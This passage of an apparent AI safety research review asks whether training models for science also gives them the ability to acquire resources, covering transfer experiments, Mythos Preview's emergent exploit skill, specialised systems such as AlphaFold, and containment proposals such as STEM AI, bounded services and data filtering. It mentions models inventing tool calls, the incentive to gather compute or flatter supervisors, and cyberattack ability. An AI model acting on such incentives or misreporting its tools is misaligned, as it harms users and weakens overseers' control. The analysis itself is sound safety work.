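| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |

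Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone improved models' performance in science, programming and planning, and did not harm instruction-following. Imitation improved performance in science but harmed programming and instruction-following. Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 publicly available reasoning models and found the same pattern, and for most of the models that did well in mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other fields.

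Planning is the most relevant result here, since both science and business need it. The jump from 10.7% to 65.4% is weaker evidence for Yudkowsky than it appears, because the copy that imitated short solutions reached 69.3% while hardly improving at mathematics. If better mathematical reasoning had caused the jump, that copy should have gained least. More likely, the base model could already plan fairly well but failed to present its answers properly.

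This matters for the paper's summary measure, the Transferability Index:

index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain on mathematics tests)

For reinforcement learning, the index on other reasoning tests is about 80. Almost nine tenths of the relative gain in the numerator comes from the planning test, because its score started so low. Without that test the index would be about 15, which is still transfer, but much less.

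Huan and colleagues suggest that imitation changes a model's internal state more than reinforcement learning does. On mathematics, the average internal state moved by 8.5 units under reinforcement learning and by about 20 under imitation. This does not fully explain why, on tests that need little reasoning, only the scores of the copy trained to imitate long reasoning collapsed. Its internal state moved by 38.2 units on those tests, only slightly more than the 36.9 units for the reinforcement-learning copy.

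Training a science specialist through imitation and letting its other abilities decay would be an unreliable way to separate scientific ability from resource acquisition, because this damage isn't selective. It weakened programming, which science needs, and did not weaken planning.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared six fields: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and questions about tables. The researchers trained models of 7 and 32 billion weights on 3,000 examples from one field at a time, then tested them on all six. The models improved at mathematics, code and science even when trained on a different field. They improved substantially at logic puzzles, program prediction and table questions only when trained on the field being tested.

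Their explanation is that pretraining had already exposed the models to a lot of mathematics, code and science, and that reinforcement learning on anything similar makes this knowledge easier to use. Skills that pretraining barely covered still have to be learned. If that is right, whether chemistry training improves a model's trading depends on how much trading skill the model already has from pretraining, which nobody has measured. The result for tables is mild evidence for Ngo's view, because reading tables of figures is a large part of running a business.

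Training on harder problems didn't transfer more widely either. When Cheng and colleagues removed the easier mathematics problems from the training data, the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME score rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on a basic programming test fell from 82.3% to 73.1%. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) reports similarly limited transfer. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained an average of 11 points in mathematics and 6 in code, but lost 0.3 points on tests that depend more on knowledge.

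### From answering questions to taking actions

Gaining resources takes a series of actions, and *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the ideal experiment on whether training on mathematics improves a model's ability to carry one out. The researchers trained one copy of the base version of Qwen3-4B, a small model, only on mathematics, and another on the same mathematics plus Sokoban, Sudoku and Minesweeper, with a program marking every move. They then tested all the copies, without further training, on ALFWorld, where an agent does household chores in a text simulation, and on WebShop, where it must find and buy a product that fits a description.

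| Test (score in %) | Base model | Mathematics only | Mathematics and games |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 22.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.0 | 35.5 | 38.2 |
| ALFWorld, chores completed | 1.3 | 11.6 | 16.1 |
| WebShop, partial credit | 8.3 | 21.8 | 42.0 |
| WebShop, fully correct | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

Training on mathematics alone made the model better at chores and more than doubled its partial credit for shopping. It didn't help the model buy exactly the right item, which the model almost never did after any kind of training. Some of the improvement must again come from learning the answer format. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test on which guessing would score 25%, so the base model, which scored 7%, was mostly failing to give a usable answer.

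Adding the games nearly doubled the partial credit again, to 42%, although Minesweeper has nothing to do with shopping. The games added practice in choosing one action after another and seeing what followed. This fits Ngo's view that the kind of training matters more than the amount of intelligence it produces. It also shows that practice doesn't have to resemble business to help with a business-like task.

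A much larger experiment had a similar result. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (Lialikova, Taekina et al., 2026) describes a model with 80 billion weights from the Russian company Yandex. Near the end of pretraining, Yandex added a stage heavy in mathematics and programming. The share of AIME 2026 problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 33% to 97%. Yandex then gave the versions from before and after this stage the same brief training to act as agents. The later version did better on every agent test. It solved 54% of a set of software repairs instead of 31%, and its score for simulated customer service rose from 69% to 74%. Of the planning and service tasks, planning a shopping trip improved least, from 27% to 29%.

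Those gains can't all come from reasoning, because the stage also included recordings of agents using tools. An earlier version went through the stage without the recordings, and after the same short course it did substantially worse than a comparable Qwen model on most agent tests. Adding the recordings closed much of the gap. The team titled its account "Reasoning Alone Is Insufficient for Agents". The improvement from adding the recordings is better evidence than the comparison with Qwen, because the two companies' models also differ in other ways.

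Yandex also found that adding new kinds of task helped more than adding tasks of a familiar kind. This is one reason developers still build separate training environments for each trade. When Yuan and colleagues trained a somewhat larger model, Qwen3-8B, on simulated airline and shop service, its success rate rose from 26% to 46% on new airline tasks and from 42% to 55% on new shop tasks. On telephone-company service, which it had never practised, its success rate rose only from 20% to 23%. When they instead used ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only the final outcome, the telephone-service rate fell to 14%. Developers' use of separate environments doesn't prove that general training could never work, since training a model on the trade itself may just be cheaper.

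Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared practised and unpractised settings more systematically in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, training agents in one of five simulated environments at a time and testing them in all five. Their 7-billion-parameter model gained an average of 41 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in the others. Training in BabyAI, a grid world that lists the permitted actions at every step, cut the model's score in WebShop, an online shopping environment, from 29 to 10. Xi and colleagues think the model had come to depend on the list of actions.

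The improvement was much larger than average for one pair of environments. After training to answer factual questions with a search engine, the same model's WebShop score rose from 29 to 47. It had learned to search for the important details instead of pasting in the whole request, and to pick the relevant facts out of long pages. Scientific ability here means finding true answers, so this is a small example of scientific ability making a model better at acquiring things. This supports Yudkowsky's view, though the gain came from using a similar kind of search in both tasks, and mathematics training might not have produced it.

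Training on practical tasks can also improve scientific ability. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) describes a training method that used only household chores. The resulting model scored 53.4% on GPQA Diamond, a science test, and 87.7% on a mathematics test, the best of the models compared. Training the model to imitate recordings of the same chores lowered the science score by 6.9 points. As in mathematics, the method of training seems to matter as much as the subject.

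### Persistence and memory

Besides reasoning, an agent doing a long job has to keep track of its goal, notice when something has gone wrong, and check that it has finished. Surge AI, a company that builds training tasks, has published two experiments on this.

The first, *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), trained a Qwen model with 122 billion weights on 363 long office tasks, such as compiling a report from spreadsheets and web pages. None of the tasks involved software engineering, but the model improved at it, going from 20.5% to 26.3% on one test of repairing programs and from 44.9% to 47.7% on command-line work. On the repair test, it ran a formal check of its own work in 73% of attempts, up from 38%, and it repeated lookups less often.

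Mehta and colleagues argue that the training changed the model's way of working more than its knowledge. After training, the model set more precise goals, kept accurate notes on its progress, returned to the main goal after fixing a local problem, and tested the result. A chemist and a shopkeeper both need these habits. A model trained to complete long research projects will probably bring the same habits to running a business, which is close to what Yudkowsky predicted. However, this was a single training run, the gains outside office work were modest, and Surge AI has a commercial interest in showing that its tasks have wide benefits.

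In the other experiment, which used only code, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained the open model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 programming tasks. The reward was the share of required features that worked, or zero if the model broke anything that had worked before in the program it was changing. Scores rose on all six outside benchmarks. On a test of building features for existing programs, the score rose from 31% to 43%. When the untrained model failed on this test, it had typically still passed 86% of the required checks, so it mostly knew enough to do the tasks, and training taught it to complete them.

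The jobs in SWE-Marathon, one of the six benchmarks, last for hours, far longer than any in the training. Some would take a human expert up to 400 hours. The trained model completed 5 of the 20 jobs, compared with 1 before training. In 2021 Ngo suggested that an agent trained on short projects might lose track of long ones. Four extra successes are few, but they suggest that a model can persist at jobs longer than those it practised on. All six benchmarks tested software and other command-line work, so they don't show that the model would also persist at running a shop.

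Memory seems to transfer less well. Xi and colleagues found that failures to keep track of the situation made up 4% of errors among agents trained in WebShop and 22% among agents trained elsewhere. An agent that remembers well in a familiar environment may lose track on unfamiliar pages. Ngo expected this pattern, but these models were small, and a scaffold that keeps notes might fix much of the problem.

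Training on mathematics can make an agent less reliable. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on school mathematics made models more likely to invent tool calls when no suitable tool was available, although the training did not involve tools. Making things up does more harm in business than in an exam, because an agent that makes up a delivery loses customers.

### Bargaining and other social skills

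None of the mathematics experiments shows a gain in dealing with people who want something different, and the evidence on bargaining suggests that general ability does little to improve it. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) had models act as sellers and negotiate contracts with seven to ten terms, such as price, delivery and service. Models scored 1 for the best possible contract for the seller, 0 for the worst and −0.3 for no deal. They trained Google's small Gemma 4 models by reinforcement learning and tested them against buyers that were not used in training.

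| Seller | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 0.504 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.515 |
| Gemma 4, 12 billion weights, untrained | 0.525 |
| Gemma 4, 12 billion weights, trained to negotiate | 0.601 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion weights, trained to negotiate | 0.623 |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra are almost certainly far better at science than Gemma, a model with 12 billion weights, but they bargained no better than Gemma did before it had practised. After about 7,200 practice negotiations, Gemma bargained better than both. If skill at science brought skill at bargaining, the two large models should have been ahead. The comparison with them was exploratory, and their settings differed from Gemma's, so the small gap between them and Gemma before practice means nothing. But the lack of a large gap in their favour counts against Yudkowsky's view.

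This could still be partly a difference in propensity. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) attributes bargaining failures to pretraining that rewards fluency and agreeableness, which prepares models poorly for strategic negotiation. A large model may be able to hold out for a better price but tend to concede. Similarly, in the persuasion experiments, training models to persuade increased their influence more than making them larger did.

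Even direct training on bargaining generalised only a little. Tabacof and Joglekar held out used-car sales from training, and only two of eight trained models clearly improved on them. The test had only 128 negotiations per model, so it may have missed small gains. But the used-car sales had the same structure as the training deals, so a general bargaining skill should have produced a clearer improvement.

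Science training probably won't teach a model to negotiate well, which helps a developer who wants a scientific model that can't bargain. But anyone who can retrain the model can easily add that skill.

### Where Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from

Computer security is the best-documented case of an ability to acquire resources developing from general skill. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to selected organisations, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) describes it as a general-purpose model strikingly capable at security tasks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the model gained this skill from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work, without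 being trained on security tasks.

To fix a flaw, a programmer has to understand how a program behaves on inputs its author never considered. An attacker needs the same understanding and also has to find an input that does something useful for the attack. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to go beyond finding flaws, by turning them into building blocks and joining several into a complete attack. That takes long planning and repeated testing, both of which training on ordinary software seems to strengthen.

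Outside testers confirmed Mythos Preview's skill at cyberattacks. It was the first model to beat a small practice network built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which notes that two years earlier the best models could barely manage beginners' tasks. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen security benchmarks and concluded that the model was a major advance in developing attacks. The model's general ability also jumped. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Mythos #3* that models had followed a clear trend on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index until Mythos rose above it, as one would expect of a larger model.

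This evidence does not come from a controlled experiment. Anthropic has not published a version of Mythos Preview without the coding training, and only the company knows exactly what the training contained. Even if the model was not trained on security tasks, its pretraining data could have covered security, since the internet has many reports on software flaws and solutions to hacking contests. The result Anthropic describes is better understood as general training making use of knowledge from pretraining, which is how Cheng, Hao and colleagues explained the mathematics case. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later made similar progress on attack benchmarks, but we can't tell from scores alone whether a developer trained for them.

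Still, this is the result that best supports Yudkowsky's view. Anthropic trained the model for one set of skills, and the model also gained another that Anthropic had not aimed for, which was strong enough to change how the company released it. Two things limit how far this result generalizes. Anthropic had trained the model to work autonomously, so it was not the pure question-answerer that Ngo expected to do badly in the real world. Breaking into software is also a kind of engineering, so a large spillover is less surprising there than it would be in business.

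### Predicting and acting

Some researchers have suspected that training a model to be a better agent reduces its understanding of the world. If so, the model best at scientific prediction would not be the one best at acquiring resources.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, compared base models with versions that developers had adapted by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer. They measured how well each could predict the next token in ordinary text, using *perplexity*:

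perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave that token a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10. Lower perplexity is better. The adapted models did worse than their base models on nine collections of text, including the kind of chat they were meant to be good at. They still did worse after Li and colleagues trained both the adapted and base models on that text.

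The adapted models also repeated the same passages across answers. In 100 answers to the same prompt, the most common ten-token sequence appeared in 60 on average. Li and colleagues call these passages anchor spans and think they serve as an outline that helps the model write long, coherent text. They argue that the trade-off between acting and predicting may be fundamental, because an agent has to narrow down what might happen so that it can rely on its own future steps, while a good predictor has to allow for every real possibility.

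But a model can be sure of its own plan and still be unsure about everything else, just as a chess player can settle on an attack and still judge the opponent's likely replies accurately. The experiment also measured skill at imitating arbitrary documents, which is very different from predicting the result of a chemical reaction. If the trade-off applied to science, reinforcement learning should make models worse at scientific questions, but in the experiment by Huan and colleagues it raised the graduate science score by 15 points. The models that Li and colleagues tested, mainly versions of Llama 2, are also several generations old.

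Later researchers have mostly tried to make prediction serve action. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) defines world modelling for agents as estimating

P(next observation | current state, action)

which is the probability of each thing the agent might see next if it took a given action. Good estimates let an agent try out an action in imagination before paying for it. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) examines whether training in such predictions really improves behaviour. At 710 points in simulated household chores, it measures how strongly a model prefers the true next observation to a false one, and measures the choice of action separately. Keeping the two scores apart is sensible, because a model could foresee the result of every action and still choose badly.

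The predictor and the agent don't have to be the same model. *Social World Models* (2025) describes a method called Foresee and Act, in which one model proposes something to do or say, another predicts how the other people will react, and the first revises its proposal. Li and colleagues had themselves suggested combining the two kinds of model. So even if no single network could be best at both predicting and acting, a scaffold could combine a strong predictor with a competent agent, and the predictor's knowledge would help the agent gain influence or money.

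## How far can systems built for a single science go?

The models in the transfer experiments had all been trained on a great deal of human writing before researchers taught them more mathematics or science, so they may already have had some business skill. A few scientific systems were not trained on human writing at all. One of them, AlphaFold, predicts the shapes of molecules but could not run even a simple business such as a vending machine. Systems like it are the clearest example of scientific ability without the ability to acquire resources, but this separation is only useful if they can do a large share of science.

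### AlphaFold and Evo 2

AlphaFold 3 comes from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs. A user enters the sequence of building blocks in each protein, DNA or RNA chain, plus the chemical structures of any smaller molecules written as text. The program returns a position for every atom and scores for how far to trust each part. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, describe how they trained it, mostly on measured structures from a public archive called the Protein Data Bank. A program shifts the atoms of a known structure at random, and the network learns to put them back. In simplified form, training reduces

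error = average of |D(x + n) − x|²

Here x is the true positions of the atoms, n is the random shift, and D(x + n) is the network's estimate of x. For a new molecule, the program starts from random positions and the network corrects them step by step.

Evo 2 works with DNA. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, trained it on 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code from bacteria, plants, animals and other life. It learns by predicting the next letter, much as a chatbot learns by predicting the next word. Stanford University (2025) explains that a user can enter the beginning of a gene and Evo 2 will complete it. It can also judge mutations, by comparing the probability it gives to a sequence with and without the change:

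score = ln p(mutated sequence) − ln p(original sequence)

A very negative score means that such a change has rarely survived evolution, so the mutation is probably harmful. Evo 2 did not need training data labeled with which mutations cause disease.

Neither set of training data contains information about prices, customers, passwords or AI models, so the networks have no way to learn what they are or that someone is training them. They also take no actions during training, so they can't discover that getting more computing time or flattering a supervisor brings more reward. Using a scaffold to connect AlphaFold to a browser and a bank account would not change this, because it would still output only atomic coordinates.

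Evo 2 is weak even in parts of biology that are missing from its training data. Its developers excluded viruses that infect plants, animals and other complex organisms as a safety measure, then found no correlation between the model's scores for mutated proteins from human viruses and how well those proteins work. Since the model did not learn about these proteins from trillions of letters of other DNA, it is very unlikely to have learned to bargain from them.

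### AlphaProof and its helpers

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-prover, is a less clean example. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Its network takes in the current state of an unfinished proof and puts out a list of promising next steps, with an estimate of how hard the rest will be. A search program then tries the steps. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, gave it a reward of −1 for every step, so the value of a position is

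V = −T

where T is the number of steps in the longest branch of the proof that remains. AlphaProof can only do better by finding shorter proofs, which leaves no room for profit or persuasion.

AlphaProof's training data covered more than the mathematics it was rewarded for. It first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and ordinary code includes programs that send emails and take payments. It then learned from about 300,000 steps in human proofs and practised on about 80 million formal problems. A version of Gemini, Google's general language model, had produced those problems by translating about a million ordinary ones into Lean.

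AlphaProof also had help at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Experts translated five of the six problems into Lean by hand. Four of the five required an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini 1.5 Pro generated hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones. It solved three problems, taking two to three days on each. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

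The finished AlphaProof prover can't run a shop, but Google DeepMind used a general model to build it. This makes it a weaker but still valid example of a system built for a single science. People could have translated the problems and guessed the answers instead, but AlphaProof would then have been far harder to build.

### Which systems made the recent discoveries?

General models produced most of the famous results of 2025 and 2026 in mathematics and computer science, but specialised systems still produce much of the best work in biology.

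| Result | System | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad silver medal standard, 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Specialised, with help from Gemini |
| Olympiad gold medal standard, 2025 | Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind | General |
| Proteins that bind to chosen targets, August 2026 | Claude directing specialised models | Both |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Claude, with a mathematician | General |
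| Fast algorithm for minimum spanning trees, November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, with three computer scientists | General |
| Results on lattice cryptography, November 2026 | An internal Claude model | General |
| First places in protein structure prediction, November 2026 | EnsembleFold | Specialised |

General models overtook AlphaProof at the Olympiad within a year. In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal, and wrote their proofs in English within the contestants' time limit.

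The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude and released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers the next day. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof can't test Yudkowsky's concession that a shallow system might find machine-checkable proofs, because Claude is not such a system.

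A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects a whole network with the lowest total weight. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method that finds one in time proportional to the size of the network, without random choices. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The three researchers checked, simplified and clarified the work of GPT-6.2 Astra.

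Lattice cryptography is a family of codes meant to withstand quantum computers. The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) describes four papers from Anthropic, based on results that an internal Claude model found. One gives a new attack, which does not break the current US standards, and three support the security of some lattice systems. This case also shows a limit to what specialisation could achieve. An attack on a code is mathematics, so a narrow theorem-prover with no knowledge of banks could in principle find one. Somebody else would have to use the attack to steal anything, but the hardest part of gaining access might already be done.

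CASP, the protein structure prediction contest, has taken place every two years since 1994. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026) reports that EnsembleFold, from Nankai University and the supercomputing centre in Tianjin, came first in several events, including predicting the structures of single proteins. The system runs several prediction engines side by side, evaluates the candidate structures and picks the best.

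Famous results are a poor measure of everyday science. According to Isomorphic Labs (2026), more than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries have used AlphaFold's database of predicted structures. A specialised system can therefore account for a great deal of scientific work even in a year when general models get more attention.

### What specialised systems leave to others

AlphaProof can try to prove any statement written in Lean, but it can't tell which statements are worth proving, so somebody has to choose them. Hubert and colleagues regard judging what is interesting in mathematics as an open research problem. They say the same of theory building, which means inventing new concepts instead of solving problems with existing ones.

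Specialised systems also can't read the literature or plan an experiment. Claude did part of this work in August 2026, when it used existing specialised models to design proteins that would stick to 15 chosen targets (Horsman, 2026, *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*). Laboratory tests confirmed working designs for 14 of them. The specialised models did the molecular prediction, while Claude decided which models to run and how to use their output. People also supplied some of the planning, in a prompt of about 30,000 tokens on how to run such a project.

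A prediction may also become valuable only once somebody has done an experiment. For 15 years, researchers believed that the protein cereblon had one main site where a drug could attach. Experimenters then discovered another, which stays hidden until a molecule binds there. Isomorphic Labs' drug design engine, IsoDDE, located both sites from the protein's sequence alone, but people had already found the new site, and somebody had to decide that cereblon was worth studying.

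Systems built for a single science also often fail to explain their results. Brixi and colleagues had to examine Evo 2's internal workings to find out that it had learned where the coding parts of genes begin and end. General models don't always explain their results either. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

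If people fill these gaps, as Isomorphic Labs' drug designers do, a laboratory can keep the two abilities separate, but its research will move only as fast as its staff can work. A general agent would fill the gaps faster, but the combined system could then do whatever that agent can do, including business. It may be better at business than the agent alone, because it could sell the results it gets with AlphaFold.

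### Is the gap between specialised and general systems closing?

General models are ahead in mathematics, and specialised provers show no sign of catching up. AlphaProof's methods are still in use, since Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis also relied on Lean to check its steps. But AlphaProof's main training took about 80,000 chip-days, the equivalent of 4,000 chips running for 20 days, and produced a system that only writes proofs. A developer could put similar effort into a general model and sell it in every field.

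General models are also closing in on older specialised systems in protein structure. Zheng (2026), in *Dream-Folding-Bench*, had 12 coding agents predict structures from an earlier CASP contest without using other neural networks. The usual score is

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage of the protein's building blocks that lie within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their true position, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 56.9 with access to databases of known proteins and 24.1 without. With the databases, agents came close to AlphaFold 3 on proteins that resemble ones with known structures. Where a search found no similar structure, they scored less than half as much as AlphaFold 3.

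Ouyang argues in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* that general models mostly remember protein structures instead of working them out. Zheng's results fit that view, although AlphaFold 3 is also less accurate when a protein has few known relatives. Agents are also bad at judging their own attempts. When they used standard physics programs to choose the better of two structures, they did barely better than chance. EnsembleFold, by contrast, came first at CASP in estimating how accurate predicted structures are.

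Specialised systems have improved since AlphaFold 3 came out in 2024. IsoDDE is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the least familiar combinations of a protein and a small molecule. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) reports that another specialised system, ESMFold2, produced an open atlas in May 2026 that greatly enlarged the known range of proteins. So general agents are catching up with AlphaFold 3 on familiar proteins, but on unfamiliar ones they may be no closer to the best specialised systems than before.

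In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, Tu (2026) gave models the start of little-studied bacterial proteins and asked them to predict the next amino acid. Claude Fable 5.2 beat every open protein model in the test. It could not do this when Tu shuffled the proteins. It still could with 56 proteins first made public after its training ended, so it had learned general patterns and not just memorised examples. Tu concludes that Anthropic trained its latest models on large numbers of protein sequences.

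GPT-6.2 Astra showed no sign of this skill, although it is otherwise one of the strongest general models. General intelligence alone was apparently not enough, which is some evidence for Ngo's view that abilities depend on what developers train. But general models sometimes do not need such training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes models that designed proteins in November by reasoning and writing code, and laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets. Three months earlier, Claude had needed specialised models for a similar job.

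The direction is unclear for whole genomes. Evo 2 can process a million letters of DNA at once, and a model that is good with proteins isn't necessarily good with the long stretches of DNA between genes.

Where the gap between general models and specialized systems is closing, general models are gaining the specialists' skills. Developers are not training specialized systems such as AlphaFold to run businesses. Scientific ability is therefore moving into models that can also acquire resources. Predicting protein structures doesn't require knowledge of money, but developers combine these abilities because a single general model is convenient and sells well.

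### STEM AI

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed STEM AI, a system that would cover much more science than AlphaFold but contain little information about people. Developers would train it purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which examine what a network computes, to make sure it never reasons about anything else. Without a detailed model of human beings, the system would be much less able to trick them, so it should be poor at gaining influence, and probably at trading.

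Hubinger raised several objections himself. One was that the best possible performer on such problems would probably have goals that bring it into conflict with humans, because resources help with almost any goal. He replied that developers might still prevent this in practice, and that this could be easier if the system doesn't model humans. Another objection was that a system thinking only about science could design a second system that thinks about everything. To prevent that, developers would have to rule out goal-directed search inside the model or limit it to the immediate task.

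He also worried that so narrow a system might not be useful enough. But purely technical problems such as protein folding could be worth more than anything else AI does, and the profits could pay for making other AI systems safe. His remaining objection, which is harder to answer, is that such a system could speed up dangerous technology without speeding up safety, because it can't think about humans and so can't help with research on making AI do what humans want. Hubinger suggested using it to develop technologies that might help indirectly, such as simulating a human brain on a computer, but he was unsure this would work.

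Hubinger said that whether the proposal could compete would depend on how hard scientific problems are for machine learning compared with fields such as language, and he mentioned protein folding and theorem-proving as promising. Since 2020, protein folding has gone as he hoped, but theorem-proving has exposed a practical difficulty, because the most successful models had learned from ordinary human writing. Most scientific knowledge is in papers that people wrote to persuade other people, so a system that must not model humans would have to learn without much of it.

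A STEM AI that knew software engineering could still be good at breaking into computers. Its developers could leave software out, but the system would then lose a good deal of its scientific ability, because scientists now write programs for almost everything.

### Many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a different way to get broad ability without one powerful agent. He expected AI to develop as a large collection of services. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. One service might predict protein structures and another translate documents, while others help engineers build new services. The collection could eventually do almost anything, but no service in it would pursue an open-ended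 goal. In a talk at EA Global (2018), Drexler described agents as products of such a system rather than its centre.

Boundedness is meant to weaken the incentive to gather resources. If a service has a fixed task and its developers penalize computing time, taking more than it needs lowers its score. This is a good reply to the argument from instrumental convergence, but it concerns a system's propensity to gather resources, not its ability to do so.

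Critics can object that a single general agent may be easier to build than thousands of services. Drexler partly agreed in 2023, when he wrote that language models suggest general agents may be more directly accessible than he had thought. He still saw no good argument that one powerful agent would be more valuable or safer. Developers can adapt a general model to a narrow role, and he thought a group of such models could do the same work at less risk.

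Under Drexler's proposal, people could also assemble a dangerous agent from the available services. His 2019 report listed this among the risks, along with misuse by people. In 2023 he wrote that he expected harmful actions by humans to be the main threat. Whether the two abilities stay separate depends largely on who coordinates the services. An agent that can call on both a chemistry service and a bargaining service can use both skills, even if each service lacks the other's.

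Drexler had imagined specialised services running on specialised systems, as structure prediction runs on AlphaFold. But one language model can now translate, answer medical questions and write code, depending on its instructions, so a specialised service can run on a general model. A company can offer Claude as a chemistry service and tell it to discuss nothing else, but its weights still contain the skills that let it run a vending business.

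## Can dangerous abilities be taken out while scientific ability stays?

Removing unwanted skills from a model's weights would protect better than telling the model not to use them, because users can get around instructions. Researchers have mostly tried to remove knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Their experiments show how cleanly a developer can remove one ability from a model that also has to be good at science, although weapons knowledge isn't a way of gaining resources. Some of the experiments also cover computer security knowledge, which can be used to gain access to systems.

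A useful removal has to greatly weaken the target ability, do little harm to related sciences, and last through further training. The last requirement matters most for *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the weights, because anyone can download these models and train them further.

### Filtering the training data

*Data filtering* means leaving chosen material out of the training data so that a model never learns from it. The developer decides what counts as hazardous and collects examples to train a classifier, a smaller program that scores every document. The developer then discards documents that score above a threshold and trains a new model from scratch on the rest. Lowering the threshold removes more hazardous text but also more ordinary science.

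In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce models without knowledge useful for biological weapons. To save computing power, they filtered the training data in two stages. They used a language model to list suspicious terms from 24,453 biology papers, then sent any document containing at least two of those terms to a classifier that assessed its subject. More than 91% of the documents skipped the second stage, and the classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

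A stricter version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with two listed terms, or 8.4% of the main training data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that this filter caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. A model can score 46% on the usual multiple-choice test by always picking the longest answer, and the team had trained its unfiltered model only until it scored about 50%. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version that never presented the choices together, and compared the probability the model gave each one. The filtered models did no better than chance on that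 version. Filtering had only minor effects on the general tests, which included school and college biology.

The team then trained the filtered models on the kind of text they had missed, to see whether the knowledge would return. The models resisted 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens, which is more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this isn't much in absolute terms, because someone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good text on dangerous biology to be harder to get than computing power. Their own text came from a project that spent over $200,000 on its data and questions.

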